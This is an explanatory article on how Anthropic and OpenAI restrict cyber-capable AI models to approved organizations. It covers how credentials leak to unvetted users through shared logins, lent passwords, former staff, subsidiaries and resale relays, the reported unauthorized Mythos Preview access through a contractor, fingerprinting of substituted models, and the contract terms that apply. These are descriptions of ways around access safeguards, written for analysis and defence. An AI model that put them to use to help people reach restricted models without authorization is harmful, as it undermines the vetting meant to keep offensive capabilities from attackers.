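# Credential sharing and unvetted users inside organizations approved for restricted AI models

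## How organizations are admitted to restricted AI models

Since early 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some of their most capable models for cybersecurity work only to users they have approved. A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer refusals, that a developer offers only to approved users. Typically, a company applies for access, the developer checks the company and its intended use, and people at the company can then use the model. A company, agency or other body that has passed this check is an approved organization.

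Developers of restricted AI models usually check an organization's identity and purpose before approving it, but not each person who will use the model. This is called organization-level vetting. Most users will be employees, but some may be contractors, staff of a subsidiary, or outsiders using a borrowed password. The organization is responsible for controlling its own credentials, meaning anything that proves a right of access to a computer system, such as a password or a security key.

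### Why developers restrict some models

In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic gives the reason as dual use, meaning that the skill that lets a security team find and fix a software flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. It is often impossible to tell from the wording of a request which of the two is asking. OpenAI's example, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to patch the code or from someone planning a break-in.

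A developer that judges requests only by their text has to refuse a lot of honest work or help some attackers. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, but the company lifts part of the block for users it has reason to trust. OpenAI does much the same. Knowing who sent a request supplies information that the text leaves out, but this works only if the sender really is the person or company the developer trusted.

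Approval can greatly expand what users can get a model to do. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an OpenAI test of how many advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, each model completed. OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with the lower of the company's two levels of approval. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model that requires the higher level, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous specialized model. The test counted completed requests, not successful break-ins, but it gives some idea of how useful a login to the specialized model would be to an attacker.

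### Project Glasswing and the programs that followed

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave an initial group of selected organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had found that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic chose not to release the model generally. Access went to launch partners including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

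On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations, based in more than 15 countries, to an initial group of roughly 50. This brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic chose organizations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

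In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. That was too many to keep choosing by hand. Security teams could already apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models through its Cyber Verification Program. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined the two routes into a new program under the same name, with three tiers that all include Mythos models. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier, where Anthropic vets each organization together with the US government. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July.

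OpenAI started its program on February 5, 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. It now calls the program Daybreak, and in August it divided the program into two tiers, Blue and Red. The table lists the tiers as of early December 2026, based on Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak. Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

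| Program | Tier | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| | Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Organizations |
| | Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organizations |
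| OpenAI, Daybreak | Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response and patch checking, with fewer refusals on some general models | Organizations and individuals |
| | Red | Penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research, with access to specialized cyber models | Organizations |

Many people outside these programs receive the results of restricted models without being able to prompt them. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. A customer whose security product returns only a list of suggested patches cannot ask for an exploit. OpenAI similarly states in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that the access it gives security firms in its partner program does not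 pass to their customers. So a bank can read a consultant's report without using the restricted model, but a bank employee who types prompts into the consultant's account is using it.

### One application, step by step

Tarnbrook is a fictional payments company with a security team of twelve. Ruth is an engineer on the team, and Pavel manages the company's accounts with AI developers. Joel, a self-employed contractor, analyzes malware for the team two days a week. Tarnbrook's subsidiary, Pellow, makes card terminals and has its own engineers and Anthropic account. Tarnbrook wants its security team to have Defense Access through Claude Console, Anthropic's service for businesses that call models from their own software.

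A user account is one person's login. A company's account, which both developers call an organization, holds its users, bills and permissions. An administrator, whom the developers variously call an "admin" or "owner", is a user who can change these. Both developers want an administrator to submit the application, so Pavel applies rather than Ruth.

Pavel begins with business verification. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for this. *Identity verification on Claude* lists the requirements: the company's legal name, address and registration number, and a physical government photo ID from the applicant, who may also have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also uses Persona for businesses. According to *API Organization Verification*, its review may include searching official business or tax records, examining documents, and screening for compliance or other risks. OpenAI may also ask for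 proof that the applicant has authority to act for the company. These checks are decent evidence that Tarnbrook exists and that Pavel is who he says he is, but nobody has checked Ruth or Joel.

Next, Pavel describes what the security team does and how it will use Claude, declares that Tarnbrook has certain security controls in place, and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days. For Red Team Access, it also wants proof of offensive work, such as testers' professional certificates or published research, and aims to answer within two weeks. It prefers evidence it can look up in an independent source, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually won't be enough.

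A developer can verify an applicant's certificates but has to take the applicant's word for how its staff will use the model. Even for an in-house team seeking Red Team Access, Anthropic's published requirements cover the team's name, lead and approximate headcount, but not a full roster. OpenAI asks for similar information about capabilities and intended work, and writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

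If Anthropic approves Tarnbrook, it attaches the approval to the company's organization ID, a string of letters and digits that identifies one company account in Anthropic's systems. One recipient has published such an approval, an e-mail of September 2, 2026 with the subject line *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*. In it, Anthropic names a single ID and tells the recipient that any other organization the team works in must apply separately. The October program keeps that rule, even for one company's Claude and Claude Console accounts, which count as separate organizations. Tarnbrook's approval therefore doesn't cover Pellow's account, but Pavel could still bring a Pellow engineer under it by inviting them into Tarnbrook's organization.

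In Claude Console, an administrator must assign an approved program to a workspace before anyone can use it. A workspace is a compartment of the organization's account with its own users, keys and permissions. The administrator creates the workspace, adds the approved users, attaches the program and sets it to active, as described in Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. Each named person with approved access fills one seat, and the two upper tiers limit how many seats an organization may fill. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns access to a role instead of a workspace. On the smaller Team plan, every user gets access automatically.

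OpenAI's equivalent of the Console workspace is a project. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, reduced refusals stay off until an owner enables them for particular projects or, for people who sign in through ChatGPT, for particular roles. (OpenAI uses "workspace" for a company's ChatGPT account.)

At this step, someone who works for Tarnbrook picks the actual users. Pavel can add more people later without a new application. In Anthropic's upper tiers, he still adds people himself, but they must be members of the team named in the application.

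Ruth now needs a credential. When she signs in through a browser, the service issues a session token, a temporary credential, so she doesn't have to sign in again for every request. For a script that scans Tarnbrook's code overnight, she uses an API key, a secret string that lets software call the model. (As of early December 2026, Anthropic accepts short-lived keys for Defense Access but will stop on December 15.) The key usually identifies a project rather than a person. OpenAI, for instance, ties each key to one organization and one project. Keys and session tokens are normally bearer credentials, which means they work for anyone who has a copy.

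Each request to Anthropic includes a prompt, the name of a model and an API key. Anthropic's server uses the key to identify the workspace and checks that the access program is active there. If a request for a Mythos model comes from outside the approved workspace, the server can return a "not found" error. OpenAI also lets the caller choose Blue, Red or standard safeguards through a setting in the request. On its newer models, requests without this setting get standard safeguards, even if they come from an approved project. The model's answers are still subject to any filters that apply at that tier, and Anthropic keeps the data by default so that it can look for misuse.

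The lookup shows that the key is genuine and the workspace is approved. The developer takes it on trust that Ruth, or anyone else at Tarnbrook, wrote the script.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

An unvetted user is a person who uses a restricted model without having been checked or authorized under the program's rules. Someone the developer has never heard of may still be a permitted user. For example, when a new analyst joins Ruth's team, Pavel adds her to the workspace. Anthropic has not checked her, but her use of the model is permitted because the program's rules let an administrator add her.

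Suppose instead that Ruth goes on holiday and gives Joel her password so that he can finish a job, or posts the team's API key in a chat with Pellow's engineers, who want their terminal software scanned. This is credential sharing, because she knowingly lets someone else use her access. She may mean no harm, but OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to share or sell access to third parties. Sharing is hard to prevent because Ruth can help Joel get past the controls. If the service sends a one-time code to her phone, for example, she can read it out to him.

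Theft has the same visible result as sharing, a stranger with a working credential, but Ruth does not take part willingly. For example, malware on her laptop might copy her session token without her knowledge. She would welcome any control that made the copy useless, and would report the theft if she noticed it. A safeguard that relies on the holder's cooperation can therefore work well against theft but badly against sharing.

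Better logins don't prevent misuse by an approved person. If Ruth uses her own account, on her own laptop, to probe a competitor's payment system without permission, she passes every check because she is who the developer thinks she is. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits activity that exceeds a user's authorization, but OpenAI would have to look at what Ruth asks the model to do to catch it.

The categories can overlap. If Joel used Ruth's password to do the job she gave him and then tried something else, that would be sharing followed by misuse. If Pavel had added Joel to the workspace with a login in Joel's own name, nobody would have shared credentials. Whether Joel would then count as a permitted colleague depends on how the developer's contract treats contractors.

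## How access reaches people the developer never approved

An approved organization can pass its access to outsiders without anyone breaking in. Joel's borrowed password is one example, and there are at least five other common routes, in addition to leaked API keys and workers hired under false names. The credential is genuine in each case, so the outsider's request looks to the developer much like the rest of the organization's traffic.

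### Six routes

The most ordinary route is a shared login. Suppose Ruth's team keeps one account for the night shift, and everyone on duty uses it, including a trainee whom Pavel never added. Nobody at Tarnbrook thinks of this as giving access away. Sharing the account saves Pavel some work and keeps the shift's conversations with the model in one place. If the program limits seats, it also lets several people use one seat. The developer sees a single user who works long hours, and if the whole shift sits in one office, the logins all come from the same network address.

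A contractor may need access before anyone has set up an account for him. An employee may lend him her password to be helpful, or because her manager tells her to. To the developer, his use looks like hers from a different laptop. The password still works when he is at another client's office.

Access usually reaches a subsidiary because someone thinks of the whole group as one company. Pavel might invite Pellow's engineers into Tarnbrook's organization because the parent has already done the paperwork. The developer would then see new named users, perhaps with Pellow e-mail addresses, and could ask who they are. If Ruth sends Pellow the team's API key instead, the developer sees only more activity in Tarnbrook's project.

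Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could once get access from wherever they were based. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any entity more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in an unsupported region (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). That rule deals with subsidiaries that apply in their own name. If a subsidiary uses a parent's or sister company's login instead, it never applies, so nobody checks who owns it.

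Former workers can keep their access if nobody revokes it. For example, an analyst leaves Tarnbrook, an approved company. Tarnbrook closes her email account on her last day but forgets to revoke her separate login to the AI developer's service, or the API key she copied into a script on her own computer. She may never use either, or she may find months later that the script still runs. The developer can't tell that anything has changed, because only Tarnbrook knows that she has left.

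A product can pass access on to many people at once. Say Tarnbrook sells shops a tool for investigating fraud, and to improve it, the product team adds a chat box that sends whatever customers type to the restricted model. The team may not know that the approval covered only in-house work. All the requests come from Tarnbrook's server and use Tarnbrook's key, so unless Tarnbrook labels them by customer, the developer sees what looks like a single program making many requests.

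Access can be resold through a relay, a service that forwards other people's requests to a model through accounts or keys it controls. An employee could sell spare capacity to a relay, or someone could register accounts solely to supply one. Qian explains that the developer sees the relay's network address, not the customer's. The customer may be another reseller, or an app with thousands of users, so even the relay's operator may not know who wrote a prompt. Some middlemen are legitimate. OpenRouter, for example, openly offers many developers' models through one service at standard rates. It works much like a relay technically, and the main difference is whether the developer has agreed to it.

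### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 21, 2026, two weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. This is probably the best-known case of outsiders using a restricted model, and most of what the public knows about it comes from one anonymous source.

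An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was looking into a report that outsiders had reached the model through a third-party vendor environment, meaning computer systems connected with an outside supplier's work for Anthropic. The company also said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Taken literally, the statement neither confirms nor denies the access.

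The source said the users belonged to a private Discord channel where people look for information about unreleased AI models. One had access to Anthropic's systems through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group combined this access with an informed guess about where Anthropic hosted the new model. The guess drew partly on details of Anthropic's past practices from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.

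The source may well have been the contractor's employee. In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, Bloomberg says the group used "access the person had as a worker at a third-party contractor", and also attributes this information to "the person". If both mentions refer to the same person, the source knew the facts first-hand but also had a motive to make them sound harmless.

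SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they could use the model in April. The claim that they avoided cybersecurity work is much weaker because it relies on the source's word. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* similarly describes the group's tasks as harmless. Anthropic could compare these claims with any prompts it had stored, but it has not published such a comparison.

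Accounts also differ on when the access began. Bloomberg puts it on the day of the announcement, and Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) dates it to April 7. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.) eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the group got in "just days after" the limited release, but also that it had used the model since launch. Schappert's commentary for Fortune, *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (2026), puts the access in February, on the day of the model's debut. Since Anthropic announced the model in April, February looks like a mistake. April 7 is the best-supported date, and it would mean the group used the model for two weeks before the news broke. The group still had access when Bloomberg published, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

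The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not one of the organizations admitted to Project Glasswing. The reported leak therefore came through Anthropic's own supply chain, which would exist even if Glasswing had only one member. It does not prove that Anthropic gave the model to too many companies, as commentators often claimed. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies probably had access. He may be right about the general risk.

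Lindner also said that if a Discord group could get in, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence for this. The group reportedly had a member with working access and an unusual interest in finding unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service might find such a person too, but the incident doesn't show that one has.

The Next Web describes the failure as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials, which seems a reasonable reading of the reported facts. The same description fits the contractor route at Tarnbrook, except that Ruth lends Joel her access so he can do Tarnbrook's work, while the contractor's employee in the Anthropic case reportedly used work access for something unrelated to the job.

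It is unclear how much Anthropic noticed. A reporter, not Anthropic, uncovered the access, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which raises the question of whether there were other cases. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic knew about the group earlier and kept quiet, though it could have. Two weeks of regular use would be easy to miss if the requests looked like a supplier's ordinary work.

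Anthropic appears to have published no findings from its investigation. Its long August 31 security statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers several other incidents but does not mention this one. No one has publicly linked the group to a cyberattack. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, classifies the matter as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage describes a risk of harm but no actual harm.

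### How often people share credentials at work

One leak is weak evidence of how common credential sharing is, but researchers have found a lot of it in other kinds of workplace.

*Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim and colleagues, 2017) surveyed medical staff about a system with strict privacy rules, where each user is supposed to have a personal login. Of the 299 people who answered the short online questionnaire, 220 (73.6%) had at some point obtained a colleague's password. All 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) had done so, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. Only 171 people could estimate how often it had happened, and their average was 4.75 times.

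As in the Tarnbrook example, some respondents borrowed a password because they had no account of their own, and others because their account had too few permissions for their work. The researchers suggested that strict rules about personal logins could increase sharing if staff need access sooner than the hospital provides it. People chose whether to answer the survey, and someone who borrowed a password once, years earlier, counts the same as someone who does it every week. So 73.6% is not the share of hospital logins being used by someone other than their owner on a given day.

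Song and colleagues (2019), in *Normal and Easy*, used two surveys to study sharing across a wider range of jobs. They found that workers regarded shared accounts more as a normal way to collaborate than as a workaround. A shared account keeps a team's activity in one place and spares people from managing separate ones. But workers also complained that they couldn't tell who had done what, got in each other's way when two people needed the account at once, and found it hard to control who still had the password. A developer investigating a suspicious prompt would face the first of these problems too, because even if Tarnbrook cooperates fully, it may not know which member of the night shift wrote the prompt.

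Neither study measured the use of restricted AI models, where sharing could be more or less common. Security engineers know more about passwords than the average office worker, and may hesitate to share if the whole team could lose its access. Hospital staff may have a patient waiting, which is a stronger reason to share than most security teams have. But restricted models have scarce seats and slow approvals, which also give people a reason to share. Given the two studies, it would be unwise to assume that a written rule against sharing will be enough, but a developer can't use them to estimate, even roughly, what fraction of its approved users break the rule.

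### The resale market

The newer evidence on AI accounts concerns people who pass on access for money. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the trade in China, where customers call the relays that provide this access "transfer stations". The relays advertise openly on shopping sites, social media and the code-sharing site GitHub, and compete on price and reliability. Qian relied on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, so her account is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

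AI developers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Qian found relays charging about one yuan for tokens that cost one US dollar from the developer. Relays typically charged 70% to 90% less than the official price, and some charged even less. Their customers included professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, as well as companies that sent their internal work through a relay.

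Qian gives three explanations for the low prices. First, relays get some of their access cheaply, for example by buying other customers' unused allowances or splitting one flat-price subscription among many people. Some accounts depend on stolen payment cards, though she could not establish how many. Second, a relay can charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheap one. Third, the relay's operator can keep every prompt and answer, and might sell them as training data for other models. Chinese developers described this practice, but Qian could not verify how widespread it is.

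Closing accounts has had limited effect on the trade. Different people supply the accounts, run the relays and sell to customers, and a relay that loses its accounts can be running again within hours, according to Qian. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one network had managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic and the White House have linked such networks to Chinese AI labs that copy American models by training on their answers. Qian argues that this focus misses the much larger number of ordinary customers. She also points out that someone who wants help with a weapon could use the same methods as a programmer who wants a cheap coding assistant.

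Qian describes a trade in models that any customer in a supported country can buy. She reports no sales of Mythos or other models restricted to approved users. Much of the cheap supply would not include restricted models, since a newly registered account or an ordinary subscription does not come with approval. A seller would need an approved account or someone inside an approved organization. This should make genuine restricted access rarer and more expensive, though a seller with one such account could still serve many customers.

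Attackers buy from this market. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the falling cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking frameworks (programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack), which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

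The agency takes resold access seriously as a source of models for criminals, but its warning does not show that any of the access was to restricted models. The agency didn't say how many attackers use resellers and how many use open models, which anyone can download. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would otherwise lack, so attacks like these don't require Mythos.

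### What a listing proves

Customers of relays often cannot tell which model has answered them, so a relay's advertisement for a restricted model does not prove that someone has leaked access to it. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. A model that relays sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00% on a set of medical questions, while the real one scored 83.82% through Google's official service.

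*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper way to check, called Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting. It uses facts that a model can barely recall or gets wrong in the same way every time. Most models give the same year for the end of a famous war, but when asked for an obscure figure, one model may repeatedly give the same wrong number while others give different ones. That wrong answer can help identify the model.

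The test has three stages. The researchers first use the developer's official service to generate obscure questions with numerical answers, and keep those to which the model gives a consistent reply. They then ask the real model again, to measure how often it disagrees with its own earlier answers. From this they calculate *p*₀, a cautious upper estimate of the normal rate of disagreement (the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval). Finally, they put the same questions to the relay. If it gives *n* usable answers and *k* of them differ from the stored ones, the researchers calculate

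P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀).

This is the probability of at least *k* differences if the relay's true rate were *p*₀. If the probability is below 5%, they flag the relay as inconsistent with the model it advertises.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers kept 681 questions, and the real model gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of them. The confidence margin raises the allowed disagreement rate to a little over 6%, so a relay with a rate of 5% would pass and one with a rate of 20% would easily fail.

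In controlled trials with 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense for a relay, meaning swaps to a cheaper model or one in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with a genuine model, or in 28 more in September 2026. It is less sensitive when a relay swaps only some requests. In simulations, the test caught a relay 95% of the time only when the relay diverted at least 15% of its traffic to a budget model, and some pairs of models required a considerably larger share.

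Fang and colleagues then tested real relays. The table covers 28 endpoints on six unnamed platforms. Each endpoint is one model as sold by one relay.

| Advertised model | Real model's disagreement with itself | Relays' disagreement with the real model | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3% | 4.3% to 47.9% | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.2% to 43.8% | 2 of 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.6% | 6.8% to 17.4% | 1 of 4 |
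| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 0.9% to 4.4% | 0 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 3.0% to 8.3% | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 2.5% to 5.7% | 0 of 3 |

Seven of the 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the advertised model, and six of those were advertised as Claude. Two of the flagged Opus endpoints were close to the threshold, so the evidence against them is weaker. But one platform's versions of Opus and Sonnet disagreed with the real models on more than 40% of the questions, which is hard to explain by chance.

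The researchers call KBF a screening method and say that finding the cause of a mismatch takes further evidence. Substitution is an obvious possible cause, and a price comparison gives some support for it. Seven platforms sold Claude at both a low and a higher price. The low-priced version of Opus failed on five of them, and the higher-priced version failed on one.

The other 21 endpoints passed, which suggests that some relays do sell the models they list. But relays can buy all of these models in the ordinary way. A restricted model is much harder to get, and its name may attract buyers who have never used it, so sellers have more reason to list one falsely. Buyers outside the access program also can't easily detect a false listing, because KBF compares the relay's answers with those of the real model, which they can't use.

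An unusually good answer doesn't prove that a relay is using the restricted model, since it may be using another strong model that is on general sale. The Discord group's live demonstration was better evidence than a listing because a journalist could watch the model at work, and Anthropic did not dispute that it was Mythos. A developer could send a distinctive prompt through the relay and search its own records for it, which would show whether the model was genuine and, if so, whose account had supplied it. The developer would still have to ask the account's owner whether the access was sold, lent to a friend or stolen.

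## Who the contracts allow to use the access

Whether Joel is an outsider when he uses a restricted model depends on what Tarnbrook agreed to when it joined the program. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid approved organizations from lending their access to other companies. Their published rules are less clear about people who work for an approved organization but aren't on its payroll.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the terms of 62 AI services and found that 48 restricted account sharing, including those that ban it only for certain purposes or in certain circumstances. Handing over a session token counted as sharing. The researchers found no rule on sharing at the other 14, but they don't read that as permission.

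The survey, from November 2026, covered services that people can use for free through websites, apps and coding tools. It is good evidence that the terms for such accounts normally ban sharing, but it doesn't show whether a business's contractors or subsidiaries count as someone else under such a ban.

### OpenAI's terms

Two sets of terms apply to an organization in OpenAI's cyber program, one of which is the Services Agreement, OpenAI's general contract for businesses. The May 2025 version allows only one person to use each account and bars the customer from sharing login details between users or transferring API keys to a third party. The night shift's shared login would break the ban on shared logins even if everyone on the shift were a Tarnbrook employee. OpenAI (2026) kept that ban in the version that the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved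 on April 30.

The other is an addendum for Trusted Access for Cyber, Daybreak's former name. The August 2026 text appears in English on the Albanian version of OpenAI's application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*.

OpenAI's term "Approved Access Credentials" covers the customer's organization ID, its API keys and the specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. It doesn't cover passwords or session tokens, but this gap is probably small, since anyone who lends a password also makes the user ID available, and the general contract bans lending passwords. The wording suggests that OpenAI approves individual user IDs. In practice, an owner in the customer's organization turns on access for users, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has to approve each user.

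The customer may give access only to "its own personnel", and only to those with a valid need. Tarnbrook's approval therefore doesn't entitle its sales staff to a login. Tarnbrook is responsible for everything that happens under its credentials, which on a plain reading includes what a thief does with a stolen key.

OpenAI bans giving third parties the credentials and separately bans giving them the model's capabilities. Tarnbrook could keep its API key secret and still break the second ban, for example through the chat box in its fraud tool. OpenAI can permit an exception in writing, but the consent wording comes at the end of the ban on sharing capabilities, so it is debatable whether it also applies to credentials.

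Tarnbrook must tell OpenAI immediately if it learns of unauthorized use or reasonably suspects it, so Pavel couldn't wait for proof. The duty also covers use for an unapproved purpose, so he would have to report Ruth if she used her own account to probe a competitor. He must also report any material change to the information in the application. OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the addendum and third parties bring claims as a result, Tarnbrook must cover OpenAI's costs, and the general contract's usual limit on liability doesn't apply.

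As of early December 2026, OpenAI's help pages for Daybreak keep the main restrictions. Access is for approved internal users doing internal security work, which OpenAI describes as "your own authorized team's work". The access doesn't cover customer traffic or security services sold to others. The help pages don't mention written consent. Instead, OpenAI directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner program.

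In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* required customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. OpenAI has since relaxed this requirement. Where project controls are available, a company can now run its customers' traffic in the same organization, as long as it turns Daybreak on only in internal projects.

Daybreak users may test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. This rule only covers which systems they may test, and doesn't permit them to do security work for clients. A consultant with a signed letter from a website's owner may lawfully attack that site, but selling the test as a service would still fall outside internal use.

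### Whether "personnel" includes contractors

OpenAI does not define "personnel" in the August addendum or in the May 2025 Services Agreement. The Services Agreement instead uses the term "End User", which can include consultants, employees of affiliated companies and even the customer's own customers. OpenAI presumably chose "personnel" for the addendum because it wanted a smaller group. The term clearly excludes the customer's own customers, but it is unclear whether it also excludes consultants.

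Other developers have been more explicit. An April 2025 contract from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, lets a customer give access to "employees, agents, independent contractors and consultants" who use the service on the customer's behalf, and the customer remains responsible for what they do (xAI, 2025). A similar sentence in OpenAI's addendum would settle Joel's case.

OpenAI's extra terms for government access do mention contractors. They limit use to approved users doing defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated. Contractors, defense companies, integrators and security vendors may take part only to support that work. The terms exclude general corporate security, commercial product development and resale, so a contractor would break them by using its government access to protect its own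 office network.

OpenAI's government terms name contractors in a list of non-government entities, which suggests that OpenAI was thinking of companies. The list is therefore weak evidence that terms which don't name contractors exclude a self-employed analyst who works inside someone else's team.

How government contractors are treated may soon matter to more agencies, because OpenAI plans to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue. On the current application form, OpenAI asks whether the applicant is a government entity or directly supports work for one, so contractors have to identify themselves.

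### Anthropic's internal and external uses

The public rules for Anthropic's program may not be the whole contract. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to present extra program terms before granting access, and the customer must accept them to take part. The program's help page is the best public guide to who may use the access, but the terms an applicant sees could include a definition that the page lacks.

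By default, approval covers internal use, meaning security work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers bug bounty research (looking for flaws in other companies' products for a reward) if the researcher does it independently and follows the program's rules. Security work for a customer, or on a product a customer uses, is external use and needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic divides external use into three types, shown here as of early December 2026.

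| Type of use | Who directs the model | What the customer receives | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The approved organization's own users | There is no customer | Included in every tier |
| Managed service | The approved organization's staff | Finished work that staff have reviewed, with no raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The product, within limits its builder sets | Results of defensive work, with no raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, if data retention is on |
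| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer, for example through a chat box | Possibly the model's raw answers | Not yet available |

Whether a product is constrained or unconstrained depends largely on how much control the customer has. A product that scans a shop's website and returns a list of suggested fixes could be constrained. If its maker adds a box where the shop can type follow-up questions to the model, the product becomes unconstrained, even if most shops never use the box.

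Anthropic asks applicants that offer a managed service how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. The applicant must also supply a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Serving customers without approval violates the program's terms, even if the customers never get a login.

Anthropic also has a rule that when an organization applying for Red Team Access relies on outside testers, the testing firm should submit its own application. An established firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can apply if it has a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference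 or similar document. Once admitted, either kind of firm still needs approval for external use before it can work for clients.

### Companies owned from unsupported regions

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 bars any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, however its staff use the model. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a payments business in Singapore, the business can't use Anthropic's models, even if all its engineers live in Singapore and its prompts come from there. If the stake were 40% and the business had no other owners from unsupported regions, it would pass this test. The threshold is easy to apply but is a limited measure of influence, since a shareholder with 40% may still have more say than anyone else.

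The rule depends on who owns the company, not on its users' nationality, so it excludes a British engineer at the Singapore business but not a Chinese citizen employed by Tarnbrook. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement has no such ownership threshold. It limits use to supported countries and excludes people and companies on US restricted-party lists.

### Five cases at Tarnbrook

Joel, the malware analyst, works under Ruth's direction and on Tarnbrook's own systems. If Pavel gives Joel his own login, Pavel has a decent argument that Joel is part of Tarnbrook's "own authorized team" under OpenAI's rules. But OpenAI could reasonably reply that Joel is a third party because he is self-employed. Pavel would need a written answer from OpenAI to be sure. In either case, Joel may not use Ruth's password, because the general contract forbids two people to use one login.

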